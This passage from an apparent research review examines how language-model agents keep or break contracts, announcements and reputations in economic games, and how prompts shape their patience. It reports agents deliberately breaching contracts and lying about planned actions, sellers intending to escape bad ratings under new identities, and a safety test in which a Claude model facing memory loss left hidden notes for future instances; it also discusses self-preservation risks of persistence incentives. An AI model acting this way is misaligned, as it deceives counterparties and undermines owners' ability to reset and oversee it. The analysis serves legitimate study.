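| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% | $347 | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% | $356 | $41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% | $366 | $55 |
| Programmed baseline | 0% | 3% | $344 | $49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. The models broke contracts about as often with a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as with a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. Another model read the agents' written reasoning and judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. It attributed the rest to bad planning or misread terms.

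Claude Opus 5 broke its contracts least often as a customer and most often as a supplier. In one case it delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped because stopping was cheaper. Its restraint as a customer resembles the last-round cooperation of Claude Opus 4.6 in Affonso's games, but it evidently isn't a general commitment to keeping contracts.

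### Was the breach short-sighted?

Withholding the last payment was the right choice for a customer told to maximise its own result. Nothing in the standard prompts suggested that the parties would deal with each other again, so a high breach rate in week eleven doesn't show how patient a model is.

If the supplier would refuse to deal again with a customer that broke a contract, even a one-in-six chance of another contract on similar terms would make honesty more profitable for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model gained about $22 on average by breaking contracts. A customer without a contract ends with a result of $200, and an honest contract improves that by about $144.

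In an endless series of contracts, the threshold G/(G + v) gives a minimum δ of 22/(22 + 144), or about 0.13, where δ is the weight of the next contract relative to this one. Sajja and colleagues prove a version of this condition for contracts in general, assuming that both sides always notice a breach. Suppliers earned an average of $56 by taking the first payment and never delivering, and $49 by delivering honestly, so their threshold is also about 0.13. These averages cover very different contracts, and some individual thresholds would be higher.

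In a further test, the prompt told agents that they were in a repeated game and that they might lose later contracts with the same partner if they breached one. Such instructions, or a direct request not to break the contract first, reduced breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%, so the models could evidently keep the contracts when they had a reason to.

It is less clear whether the agents weighed the future. The added sentence didn't give the probability or value of later contracts, so they had little basis for a calculation and may have read it as a hint that breaches were unwelcome. A clearer test would state the chance of another contract and vary it. A customer that weighs future contracts should withhold the payment when the chance is 5% and pay when it is 50%.

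Sajja and colleagues report that these instructions cost the agents money, but their calculation covers only the current contract. A customer who pays gives up $22, which would be a good investment if another contract followed. The suppliers' losses are harder to justify, because with both instructions their profits fell well below those of the programmed supplier, which also kept almost all its contracts. The agents acting as suppliers may have been overcautious, for instance by buying more ingredients than they needed.

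Keeping a contract can also be rational when the parties will never deal with each other again, according to an argument Sajja and colleagues take from the philosophy of "resolute choice". If others can see an agent's plans before they sign, an agent that plans to cheat gets no contracts. An agent does better if it commits to honesty and then follows through, even when cheating would gain it more once the contract is signed. The argument could apply to software agents whose partners can inspect or simulate them.

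But it works only if the planned breach would leave the partner worse off than having no deal, and Sajja and colleagues acknowledge that late breaches may not. In their data, a supplier earned about $49 from an honest contract and would lose roughly $20 to $30 of that if the customer skipped the last payment. On average, the supplier would still profit from signing with a customer it knew would cheat.

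### Saying one thing and planning another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. The plan can show whether an agent intended to break its word before making the announcement, which its action alone can't. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds. In one of them, the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheaply and 2 if all order expensively, but each person always earns more by ordering the expensive dish.

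The table shows how often agents acted against their own announcements in the first and tenth rounds when all five agents used the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| Public goods (a shared pot) | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Tragedy of the commons (a shared lake) | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
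| Volunteer's dilemma | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| El Farol (a bar that may be too full) | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
| Weakest link (a joint project) | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

Over all 18 combinations and ten rounds, agents broke their word 49% of the time, and in about four-fifths of those cases they had already planned the deception in private. The share of planned cases varied widely. When GPT-5.2 broke its word, it had nearly always planned to in the diner's dilemma, but it had planned to less than 5% of the time in the volunteer's dilemma, where it usually changed its mind after hearing the others.

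The procedure may have encouraged planned deception. The planning prompt contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, along with an instruction to maximise its own outcome. The first round's prompts also didn't mention later rounds, so the agents had no reason yet to protect a reputation. The later rounds are more informative because the agents knew they were meeting the same players again, although they were never told how many rounds there would be.

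Lying declined in some games, but honesty didn't always bring cooperation. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 went from breaking nearly every announcement to breaking about one in twenty, but by the end it was mostly announcing that it would contribute nothing. Its average payoff in the last round was 5.03, almost exactly the 5 that players get when nobody contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 also became honest, and its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so average contributions rose from nothing to about two of the five available tokens.

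Breaking an announced plan could also be harmless. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word 98% of the time and earned almost the full cooperative payoff of 3, while GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs about as often and earned 2.

After each round, agents rated how far they trusted each of the others, from 1 to 5, and saw the ratings they had given when they planned the next round. Claude's average rating in the public goods game rose from 1.00 to 4.19 as the agents began to keep their word. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2's ratings stayed close to 1, and the lying continued. Distrust could hardly have restrained those agents, because they never saw the ratings they received, and everybody was already ordering the expensive dish, so a bad rating had no consequences for them. No version of the games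 left out the ratings, so it isn't possible to tell whether the ratings helped Claude.

### From promises to enforced contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares promises with contracts that a computer enforces. Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to use its own chips for some of the other's later moves and then refuse when the time comes.

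Across six models, players failed to honour 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Each game was independent, so a player that had already received all the help it needed had no selfish reason to keep its promise. Haiku's near-perfect record is therefore hard to explain as an effort to secure future help from the other player.

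Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- A coded contract listed the squares that each player would pay for. The program transferred the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't pay lost all its points.
- A natural-language contract covered the same kind of help, but the agreement remained a conversation, and another model decided at each move whether it applied.
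- A points contract transferred part of a player's final score to the other player if it reached its goal.

The coded contract worked best, raising the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player did not gain significantly.

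On boards where each player needed the other, the natural-language contract reduced the share of games in which both finished to 46%. Each player needed help with two squares, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 per player. Players with the coded contract usually arranged more help during the game. Those with the natural-language contract made about half as many offers, and they cited the contract in 94% of their explanations for declining to trade, compared with 74% under the coded contract.

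On the boards where only one player needed help, 39% of the points contracts gave points to just one player. Such one-sided contracts can be sensible, because the weaker player has a reason to offer points for help that the stronger one would otherwise not give.

The coded contract shows what enforcement adds, but it can't show whether agents value a relationship. Neither can the binding payments that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

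### Knowing whom to trust

A relational contract requires each side to remember how the other behaved and to act on what it remembers. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies these two abilities separately. Five agents negotiate over a series of projects. Each deal settles five issues and needs four votes, and one agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents rate how much they trust the others, and they carry only these ratings into the next.

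The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations. In the most dependable method, the model counted good and bad behaviour and a formula calculated the rating. But agents with ratings didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents without them unless the prompt explained how to use the ratings. With that explanation, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing ratings, under the best possible instructions, and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, but if one raises the rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase.

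The voting rule makes the result less surprising. Since the saboteur can always vote no, a deal needs the votes of all four honest parties. An honest party that knows who the saboteur is still has to satisfy the other three honest parties. In Brown, Falk and Fehr's market, a firm that distrusted a worker could make its next offer to someone else, which these agents couldn't do.

A higher agreement rate isn't always an improvement. In baseline tests by Sarker and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5% of negotiations, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own minimum, was 67.8%. With reasoning, its agreement rate was 95.5% and its rate of invalid agreements was 14.7%. The study measures only whether the parties reach a deal, since nobody has to carry it out afterwards.

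### Do agents lack the norms and payments that people rely on?

Hadfield and Koh argue that relational contracts depend on shared norms and on the parties' ability to pay each other, and that agents trained on narrow goals may lack these. The experiments support the claim about norms better than the claim about payments.

The catering agents had money and could agree on any payment schedule, but payments can only shift the temptation to break the agreement from one side to the other. Suppose the last delivery costs the caterer $10 to make. If the customer pays first, the caterer can save $10 by not delivering. If the customer pays afterwards, the customer can keep the price, which must be at least $10 for the caterer to accept the deal. In the model of Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, payments help by dividing the value of a continuing relationship between the two sides, but the catering agents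 had no such value to divide.

The prompt made the models' goals narrow. Adding one sentence to it prevented most of the breaches, so the models must have learned in training that people are expected to keep contracts, or at least how to behave as if people are expected to. The experiment shows that an instruction to maximise profit can override that norm. It doesn't test Hadfield and Koh's concern about training, since none of these models was trained only to make money.

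Agents' difficulty with filling gaps in an agreement seems to be a more basic weakness. Macaulay's businessmen relied on custom when an agreement was incomplete, but the players with natural-language contracts used the gaps as a reason to refuse help that both of them needed.

Norms also work only if agents share them, and agents from different developers may not. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma, it earned an average of 0.02 per round while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as non-binding.

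That explanation fits the GPT-5.2 group, whose majority deceived others 79% of the time. It fits the Claude group poorly, because the Claude agents deceived others only 14% of the time. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and that Llama ordered the cheap one in about half of the rounds. In most of those rounds, the Claude agents had probably said truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, and Llama helped pay for it anyway.

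## Can reputation restrain an agent that can be replaced or renamed?

A language model agent that cheats may escape the bad reputation that a human trader would have to live with. The agent may keep no memory of last month's orders, its owner can run thousands of copies or replace the underlying model overnight, and it can easily return under a new name. Each of these weakens the link between cheating today and losing business later, which the supplier's calculation depends on. Economic theory specifies fairly precisely when reputation still works, but researchers have tested only parts of that theory on real agents.

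### Whose future is at stake?

Suppose the supplier in the earlier example is a language model, and its owner will switch to a newer model next month. The owner keeps the customer account, the reviews and any future profits. If the current model delivers poor quality, the owner may lose about 75 of those profits, while the model loses nothing. Reputation can therefore restrain the model only indirectly. The owner can choose a model that treats customers well or instruct its model to do so, or the model can look after the owner's long-term interests without being told.

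*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a lasting agent by its records and by who has the authority to continue them, so the agent can continue after its model is replaced. Copying the memory doesn't copy this authority, so although two copies may remember the same deals and give the same answers about who they are, only the authorised one may continue as the agent. When several copies work at once, someone has to specify which copy is responsible for what.

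This definition suits owners better than customers, because a model the owner has since replaced may have earned the agent's good record. The new model may not even keep to the agent's stated identity. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tested several models and found that they kept some parts of the stated identity and left out others.

If copies of an agent all trade under one name, a single dishonest copy puts the whole business at risk, although a copy that sees only its own deal may not take this into account. If each copy has its own name, the owner can let one copy's reputation be ruined and keep trading under the other names. However, Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, so a customer cheated by one copy has reason to distrust the others, if it can find out that they run on the same model.

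### When does it pay to cash in a good name?

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can abandon its reputation and start again. Reputation has two measures, each running from 0 to 1. Its level is how well customers rate the agent, and its maturity is how much evidence supports that rating. Both attract business. In the version they solve numerically, business is proportional to the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with a perfect rating but a maturity of 0.04 attracts only a fifth of the maximum.

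In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money that customers have entrusted to it. After stealing, it restarts from a penalised state with a low rating, a thin record or both. Stealing pays when

(θ − f)B + c − K > δ(W − R).

B is the business the agent handles this period, f the share of it the agent earns as a fee, θ the share it can steal, c the effort cost it saves by not doing the work, and K the cost of a new identity. W is what its reputation will be worth next period if it stays honest, and R is what the penalised state will be worth. The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is what the agent loses later if it does. In the original example, a supplier that cheated lost everything, but here the agent loses only the difference between its old and new positions.

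Patience makes cheating less attractive because it gives more weight to that difference. A more expensive identity also makes cheating less attractive because it raises K, while faster rebuilding makes it more attractive because it raises R. A larger sum at stake raises both sides of the comparison, so its effect depends on the other numbers.

In the numerical version's baseline, the agent earns a 6% fee and can steal 70% of the money it handles. On a scale where the largest possible business is 100 a month, a new identity costs 5 and starts with business of 1 a month. For simplicity, we assume that reputations change slowly enough to be treated as fixed, and we ignore the cost of effort. An honest agent with business of B a month earns 0.06B every month, worth 0.06B/(1−δ) in total, while a cheat gets 0.7B − 5 plus the small value of its new start.

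| Monthly business | Honesty, δ = 0.90 | Cheating, δ = 0.90 | Honesty, δ = 0.95 | Cheating, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 48.0 | 24.1 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 120.0 | 66.1 |

At δ = 0.95, the agent is honest at every size, but at δ = 0.90 it cheats once its business passes about 45 a month. Each extra unit of monthly business adds 0.70 to what the agent can steal and 0.06/(1−δ) to the value of staying honest. The second amount is 1.20 at δ = 0.95 and 0.60 at δ = 0.90, and it equals 0.70 at δ = 0.914. Below that value of δ, only the cost of starting over keeps the agent honest, and this cost matters less as the business grows.

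An agent of this kind has a clean record until it steals, so even a long record is poor evidence that it will stay honest. The customers in the model don't allow for this, because they decide how much business to bring based only on the agent's reputation. A platform that did the calculation at δ = 0.90 could cap the agent's business at 40 a month.

### How fast can a new name recover?

The table covers only agents that never rebuild their business after cheating. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.95 and business of 100 a month can recover fully under a new name, but earns nothing until it has recovered. Honesty is still worth 120, so a recovery that takes n months costs the agent 120 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

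| Months until business recovers | Value of the lost business | Cost of a new identity needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 53 |
| 6 | 32 | 38 |
| 12 | 55 | 15 |
| 24 | 85 | 0 |

If a new identity costs 5, the agent cheats when it can regain customers' trust within 15 months. The fee for opening an account is therefore a poor guide to how well a market deters cheating. Replacing a free account can still mean losing a lot of income if customers take two years to trust a newcomer.

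An agent that cheats may also do better by keeping its old name. If each new rating counts for 10% of the score, one theft lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.9 and reduces business by only about 5%. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future reputation, cheating is more attractive when the agent keeps more of its reputation afterwards. In most of their numerical results, cheating is worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent must start again under a new name. A score that changes slowly therefore deters cheating only if a serious theft cancels the old record, because otherwise the thief keeps most of its reputation.

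These results are theoretical, since Gatta and colleagues solved the model on a computer but did not test it on language models. An agent that misjudges its future, or is honest for other reasons, could behave differently.

### Deposits

A market can also require the agent to put down a deposit, which it loses if it cheats. In the example with δ = 0.90 and business of 100, a deposit of 10 means the agent can gain only 60 by stealing instead of 70, so cheating is worth about 55.5 in total. If the locked money could have earned 3% a month elsewhere, the deposit costs an honest agent 0.3 a month. This lowers the value of honesty from 60 to 57, but honesty is now worth more than cheating.

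The deposit is much smaller than the possible theft because reputation provides most of the deterrence. Deterring an agent that planned to do one job and disappear would take a deposit of about 66.

A deposit of 1 reduces the gain from cheating by 1, but it also reduces the value of honesty by the monthly return the locked money could have earned, divided by 1−δ, which is 0.3 in the example. If the money could earn more than 1−δ a month, a larger deposit would reduce the value of honesty by more than it reduced the gain from cheating. Gatta and colleagues prove that even then, when reputations barely change, raising the deposit never makes an honest agent cheat, provided the cost of the deposit stays below the fee. They leave open whether it could do so at higher costs.

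Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. A deposit grows with the agent's business, which makes extra business less profitable and gives the agent less reason to impress customers. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Paying interest on it would reduce both problems.

Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a marketplace of GPT-4o agents. Sellers who advertised high quality could put down $8 a unit, which made cheating on those units less profitable than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. The deposit option reduced the number of fakes, raised sellers' profits by about a third and nearly doubled buyers' gains. When sellers received messages about a price war, however, there were about as many fakes with the option (8 per run) as without it (10).

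Like the binding contracts described earlier, these deposits restrain even an agent that may disappear tomorrow. But the true quality of every good was available in the simulation, whereas a real market would need somebody to judge each complaint.

### Making newcomers pay their dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models disposable names in a large community whose members are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and in each round some members leave and others join.

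If names are permanent, the community can cooperate almost all the time by punishing each defector in the next round. But a defector who can change names freely can avoid punishment by posing as a newcomer. The members could deter everyone by agreeing to stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects, but then a single mistake or one malicious member would end cooperation for the whole community.

In a sturdier arrangement, a newcomer who meets an established member cooperates, and the established member is allowed to defect. A member who cheats and changes names has to go through this again, which removes the gain from cheating. If a tenth of the members leave each round, established members need to defect in about 58% of these meetings, and the average payoff is about 5% below full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where mistakes occasionally happen, no other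 equilibrium does substantially better. Innocent newcomers are therefore worse off because others can change their names.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor but honest members. The same problem would arise among AI agents if one handled 100 a month and another 10,000.

Language models don't seem to penalize newcomers on their own. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which draws on 3.3 million model calls, reports that groups of capable agents show no hostility to a newcomer with no record. In the tournaments by Tewolde and colleagues, models even cooperated more with a partner who had no record than with one who had just cooperated. If agents in real markets behave this way, an agent that cheats would lose little by changing its name. It might also lose little by keeping its old name, since customers in the market that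 Erlei and Meub built rarely punished dishonest experts.

When Lei and colleagues questioned their GPT-4o sellers, about 63% of the answers showed an intention to shed bad ratings by returning under a new identity. The researchers also observed sellers re-entering the market. The percentage probably overstates how often the sellers would do this, since the same sellers all said they would cheat in a final round and then mostly didn't.

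### Registers and records

Friedman and Resnick also proposed a remedy that preserves privacy. A trusted intermediary gives each person one anonymous name per community and never issues a second. Cryptography can prevent the intermediary from learning who holds which name. Members can still use ordinary names, but others treat those with suspicion, so honest members choose the permanent names and nobody has to pay dues.

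For permanent names to work, the intermediary must be able to tell one person from another. Software has no natural equivalent of a person, because an owner can make a thousand copies of an agent in a minute. The permanent name would therefore have to belong to the owner, and any new copy or model would inherit the owner's record.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two legal versions of this idea. The first is to register every agent that makes contracts to a person or company legally responsible for whatever the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who gives an agent only a general goal may foresee very little. The second is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, that customers can sue in its own name. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize, which would act much like a deposit.

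Whoever runs a register also has to decide how long to keep records. Permanent records increase the penalty for cheating, but Hadfield and Koh cite research in which erasing them helps. If customers all choose the few agents with long, favourable records, newcomers never get the chance to prove themselves. In some models, cooperation is also more robust when players remember less. An agent blacklisted for ever after accidentally breaking one contract has no reputation left to protect. An AI agent's old record may also describe a model that its owner has since replaced.

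Agents might falsify their records too. Hadfield and Koh cite Pei's theoretical result that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among those with medium-length lives. By contrast, a longer future always favours honesty in the supplier's calculation.

Agents could also be allowed to trade their records. Friedman and Resnick mention a model in which people who can sell their names privately have a reason to behave well to the end, since a damaged name sells for less. An agent whose owner was about to retire it would then still have something to lose. But a buyer might want the name only to exploit its good reputation. Researchers have yet to test any of these arrangements on language model agents at the scale of a real market.

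### Giving the agent a future of its own

The proposals so far act on the owner or on a name. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tries to act on the agent itself by making its continued identity an incentive. The agent is a personal assistant that keeps its memory and accounts for months. A ledger records how long and how well it has served, and verified good results earn it more computing resources and wider permissions. Su defines the agent's δ as the share of its future payoff that depends on its current identity surviving. If the owner resets or replaces the agent, δ is zero.

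In Su's model, an agent gets a bonus for each success that the owner verifies and loses all later bonuses after a verified failure. Suppose hard work brings the agent a net gain of 4 per task and slacking brings 5. According to Su's formula, the agent works hard if δ is at least (5 − 4)/5, or 0.2.

That threshold is too low, because the formula assumes that slacking always ends the bonuses and hard work always keeps them. Suppose the owner checks every task, and hard work succeeds 90% of the time and slacking 60%. The agent may then lose its bonuses despite working hard, or keep them despite slacking. This element of luck makes keeping the same identity a weaker incentive and raises the required δ to about 0.48.

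Su's tests provide little evidence about whether it works. In a simulation with programmed agents, removing the rewards for long service changed the return on resources by only 0.1%. Su explains that the bonuses alone already made effort worthwhile, so the agents didn't need future rewards to motivate them. A separate experiment gave 60 tasks to real models. Telling them that their bonus and "continued employment" depended on success had no detectable effect: they succeeded 87% of the time with the message and 90% without it. But three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the models always succeeded, and nothing carried over from one task to the next.

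If the scheme did work, Su warns, an agent that gains from continuing to operate would also lose from being shut down, and a capable one could learn to protect itself. Hadfield and Koh recount a safety test in which a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. Su's safeguards include giving new agents few permissions, checking results through several independent channels, and letting the owner reset the agent at any time without its agreement. But the more readily an owner resets the agent, the smaller δ becomes, which weakens the incentive. Su also warns that if the owner measures the wrong thing, an agent that responds well to incentives will pursue it more effectively.

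## How far can a prompt change these preferences?

An agent's owner usually can't retrain the underlying model but can rewrite its system prompt in a minute. Some rewrites work well. One added sentence stopped most of the catering agents from breaking their contracts, and the models in EconEvals could nearly always apply an interest rate given in the prompt. Telling a model to be patient, or to play a patient person, is much less reliable, and in some experiments it had the opposite effect. Prompts also complicate the evidence on repeated games, because many experimenters instructed agents to consider the future while studying whether they would.

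### Facts, goals, characters and preferences

Suppose the supplier's owner wants it to take the customer's future orders into account. The prompt can help in four ways.

| What the prompt does | Example |
|---|---|
| States a fact | This customer has a 10% chance of leaving each month. |
| States a goal | Maximise the total profit from this customer. |
| Assigns a character | You are a patient investor. |
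| Names the preference | Treat a dollar next month as worth 98 cents today. |

A fact in the prompt can change what a calculating agent should do without changing how much it cares about later payoffs. If the customer's monthly chance of leaving rises from 10% to 25%, for example, cheating becomes profitable for the supplier.

A goal determines what the agent should add up. An agent told to maximise total profit must count every month's profit equally, so it should cheat only if the chance of losing the customer is above 20% a month. If it cheats when that chance is 10%, it has done the task badly, and we learn nothing about whether it prefers early payoffs. The same applies to the job-search models described earlier, which were told to maximise lifetime income.

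A prompt gives the agent a preference between present gains and future relationships only if it assigns a character or states the preference directly. The model has to infer how patient a character would be, but it doesn't have to interpret a preference stated as a number.

To measure how patient a model is by default, an experimenter would have to state the facts without giving a goal, but such a prompt isn't neutral, because the model then has to guess what its owner wants. Yao and colleagues had this problem with their competing firms. They told some agents to consider only the current round and others to maximise their total over a stated number of rounds. When they left out the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the result depended heavily on the model. In such a case, there may be no stable default to measure.

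### Games that supply the foresight

Most experimenters state a goal in the prompt, and the goal usually covers the later rounds. The table shows what agents were told in five studies.

| Study | Facts about the future | Goal | Character or preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Open-ended, or a fixed number of rounds | Largest discounted total | Self-interested, rational and "far-sighted", with a stated discount factor |
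| *The Memory Curse* (2026) | 99% chance of another round | Largest long-run total | None |
| *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) | Many rounds | Most points in total | A human who is bad at computing strategies |
| Yao and colleagues, long-term version | A stated number of rounds | Largest total | None |
| Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* | Ten rounds | Smallest total penalty | Cooperative or selfish |

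*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* goes furthest in prompting agents to consider future rewards. Its prompt defines "far-sighted" as maximising the discounted reward over all remaining rounds, and tells the agent to consider before each choice whether deviating would raise its total payoff. The researchers argue that this wording only sets the objective their theory assumes, and doesn't tell agents to cooperate or look after their reputations. They add that it can't explain differences between versions of the game, because it is the same in all of them.

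That is a good defence for the question they were asking, because some of their agents gave when a reputation was valuable and refused when it wasn't, even though the prompt included the word "far-sighted" both times. But a company that deploys the same models with a prompt about this month's sales shouldn't expect the same behaviour.

*The Memory Curse* examines how longer records of past play affect cooperation. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that another round is 99% likely and continue, "Therefore, your goal is to maximize your total payoff in the long run". The goal doesn't follow from that probability, because a very impatient player could expect 99 more rounds on average and still take the gain from defecting now. The wording doesn't undermine the comparison between long and short records, but a high rate of cooperation in this game wouldn't show whether the model had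 responded to the likelihood of another round or to the instruction.

Giving the model a character can cause the same problem. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tests whether open models cooperate as people do over 100 rounds. The researchers disguised the game by calling the two actions blue and yellow. But the prompt describes the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", so if the model plays like people do, this description may be the reason.

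Some prompts make the character part of the goal. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gave models three versions of the instruction to maximise their final score. The plain version asked them to be efficient and strategic. Another described a player who wanted to reach its score as cooperatively as possible and had no wish to deceive its opponent. The third said the player could consider misleading its opponent whenever that helped. Because the prompts stated the disposition openly, differences between the versions show how well models follow such instructions, not what they would prefer without them.

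These details matter because some models don't take the long view unprompted. *SODE* kept the model and the game fixed and added a brief reminder to optimise the total payoff across rounds. The models, which included three small ones trained to reason before answering (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think), played 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or exploitative. The reasoning models tended to favour the immediate payoff without the reminder, but several of them based their cooperation more on the partner's behaviour when they received it.

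These models could probably reciprocate but didn't take later rounds into account until the prompt mentioned them. The reminder may instead have hinted that the researchers wanted cooperation, but a model that took it as a request to be nice should have cooperated more with exploitative partners too, which wouldn't count as conditional cooperation.

An experimenter could use the supplier's game to separate the prompt's influence from the model's own preferences. They would set the monthly chance of losing the customer at 10% or 25%, and include or omit the sentence about total profit. If the model's choices change with the chance of loss only when the sentence is included, its concern for future profit comes from the prompt. If they change either way, the model gives some weight to future profit without being told to.

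### "You need to be future-oriented"

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* provides the most direct test of a named preference. Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell one cent at a time, from 20 cents to 13. Each model had to give the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. A model that switches to waiting when the earlier payment is 19 cents has a discount factor of about 19/20, or 0.95, for the three extra weeks.

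The researchers put one of several instructions before the list, such as "you need to be future-oriented" or "you need to be present-oriented". They define manipulability as the average discount factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. Discount factors on their scale run from 0.62 to 0.95, so the highest possible manipulability score is 0.33.

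Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both generate reasoning before they answer, came close to that maximum. The other models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and the non-reasoning versions from DeepSeek and xAI, shifted little or inconsistently. GPT-4o even discounted the later payment more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

The score has some weaknesses as a measure of how well a model follows instructions. Even the smallest reward on the list for waiting far exceeds market interest, so a model that discounts at ordinary market rates would be at the top of the scale without being told to be future-oriented. Its score would depend entirely on how it responded to the instruction to be present-oriented, which doesn't say how present-oriented to be. A model that responded by switching at 16 cents would require a 25% return for a three-week wait, which is very impatient,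 but it would score only about 0.15.

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same question, so GPT-4o's shift in the wrong direction may mean very little. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave one answer every time, whatever the instruction. In a conversation that the researchers reproduce, a DeepSeek model first switched at 14 cents and then, when asked again, at 16. That changes its discount factor by 0.10, almost a third of the maximum score, with no instruction about time.

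The prompt asked for the number and "nothing else", which may have helped the two reasoning models. A model without hidden reasoning had no chance, before answering, to work out what being future-oriented implied for a choice between 17 cents and 20 cents.

DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini chose later payments when told to play a finance minister and sooner ones when told to play somebody living through a national disaster. They also leaned towards the later payment when told to act as an AI. No model changed its answers based on whether the prompt placed the person in Iran, the United States or Europe.

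Mazyaki and colleagues regard this as a failure to personalise, but it is debatable whether a model should infer someone's patience from their country. A disaster gives a person good reasons to want money soon, such as scarce supplies and doubt about whether the later payment will arrive. Country of residence is much weaker evidence about an individual. Human answers would help to settle what response is sensible, but the researchers mention a comparison with human subjects without giving a sample size or results.

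Telling a model to "discount at 5% a year" seems to work better than telling it to "be future-oriented", judging by how reliably the EconEvals models applied a stated interest rate. Those models may have done better for other reasons, since most were newer and all could reason in writing. But a stated rate also gives the model a right answer to work out, which a general instruction doesn't.

### "Think of yourself as a rational investor"

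*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking a model to decide rationally removes human biases. It covered twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, released between 2022 and 2024. The models answered 16 questions that psychologists had used to document biases in people, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The paper labelled an answer rational if it agreed with standard economic theory and human-like if it showed the bias that most people show.

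Only one of the 16 questions was about time. It tested for hyperbolic discounting, and the four largest models answered it almost uniformly over 100 repetitions.

| Model | Rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, newer and larger models instead gave more rational answers. We can't conclude much about time preferences from this, because a hundred near-identical answers to one question are little better as evidence than a single answer.

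Bini and colleagues then added a sentence before the questions telling the model to answer like a rational investor and decide by expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percentage points on average. A different sentence, about being a real-world retail investor, lowered it by 3.9 points. Models were also more likely to report answering by analysis instead of intuition after the first sentence, and less likely after the second.

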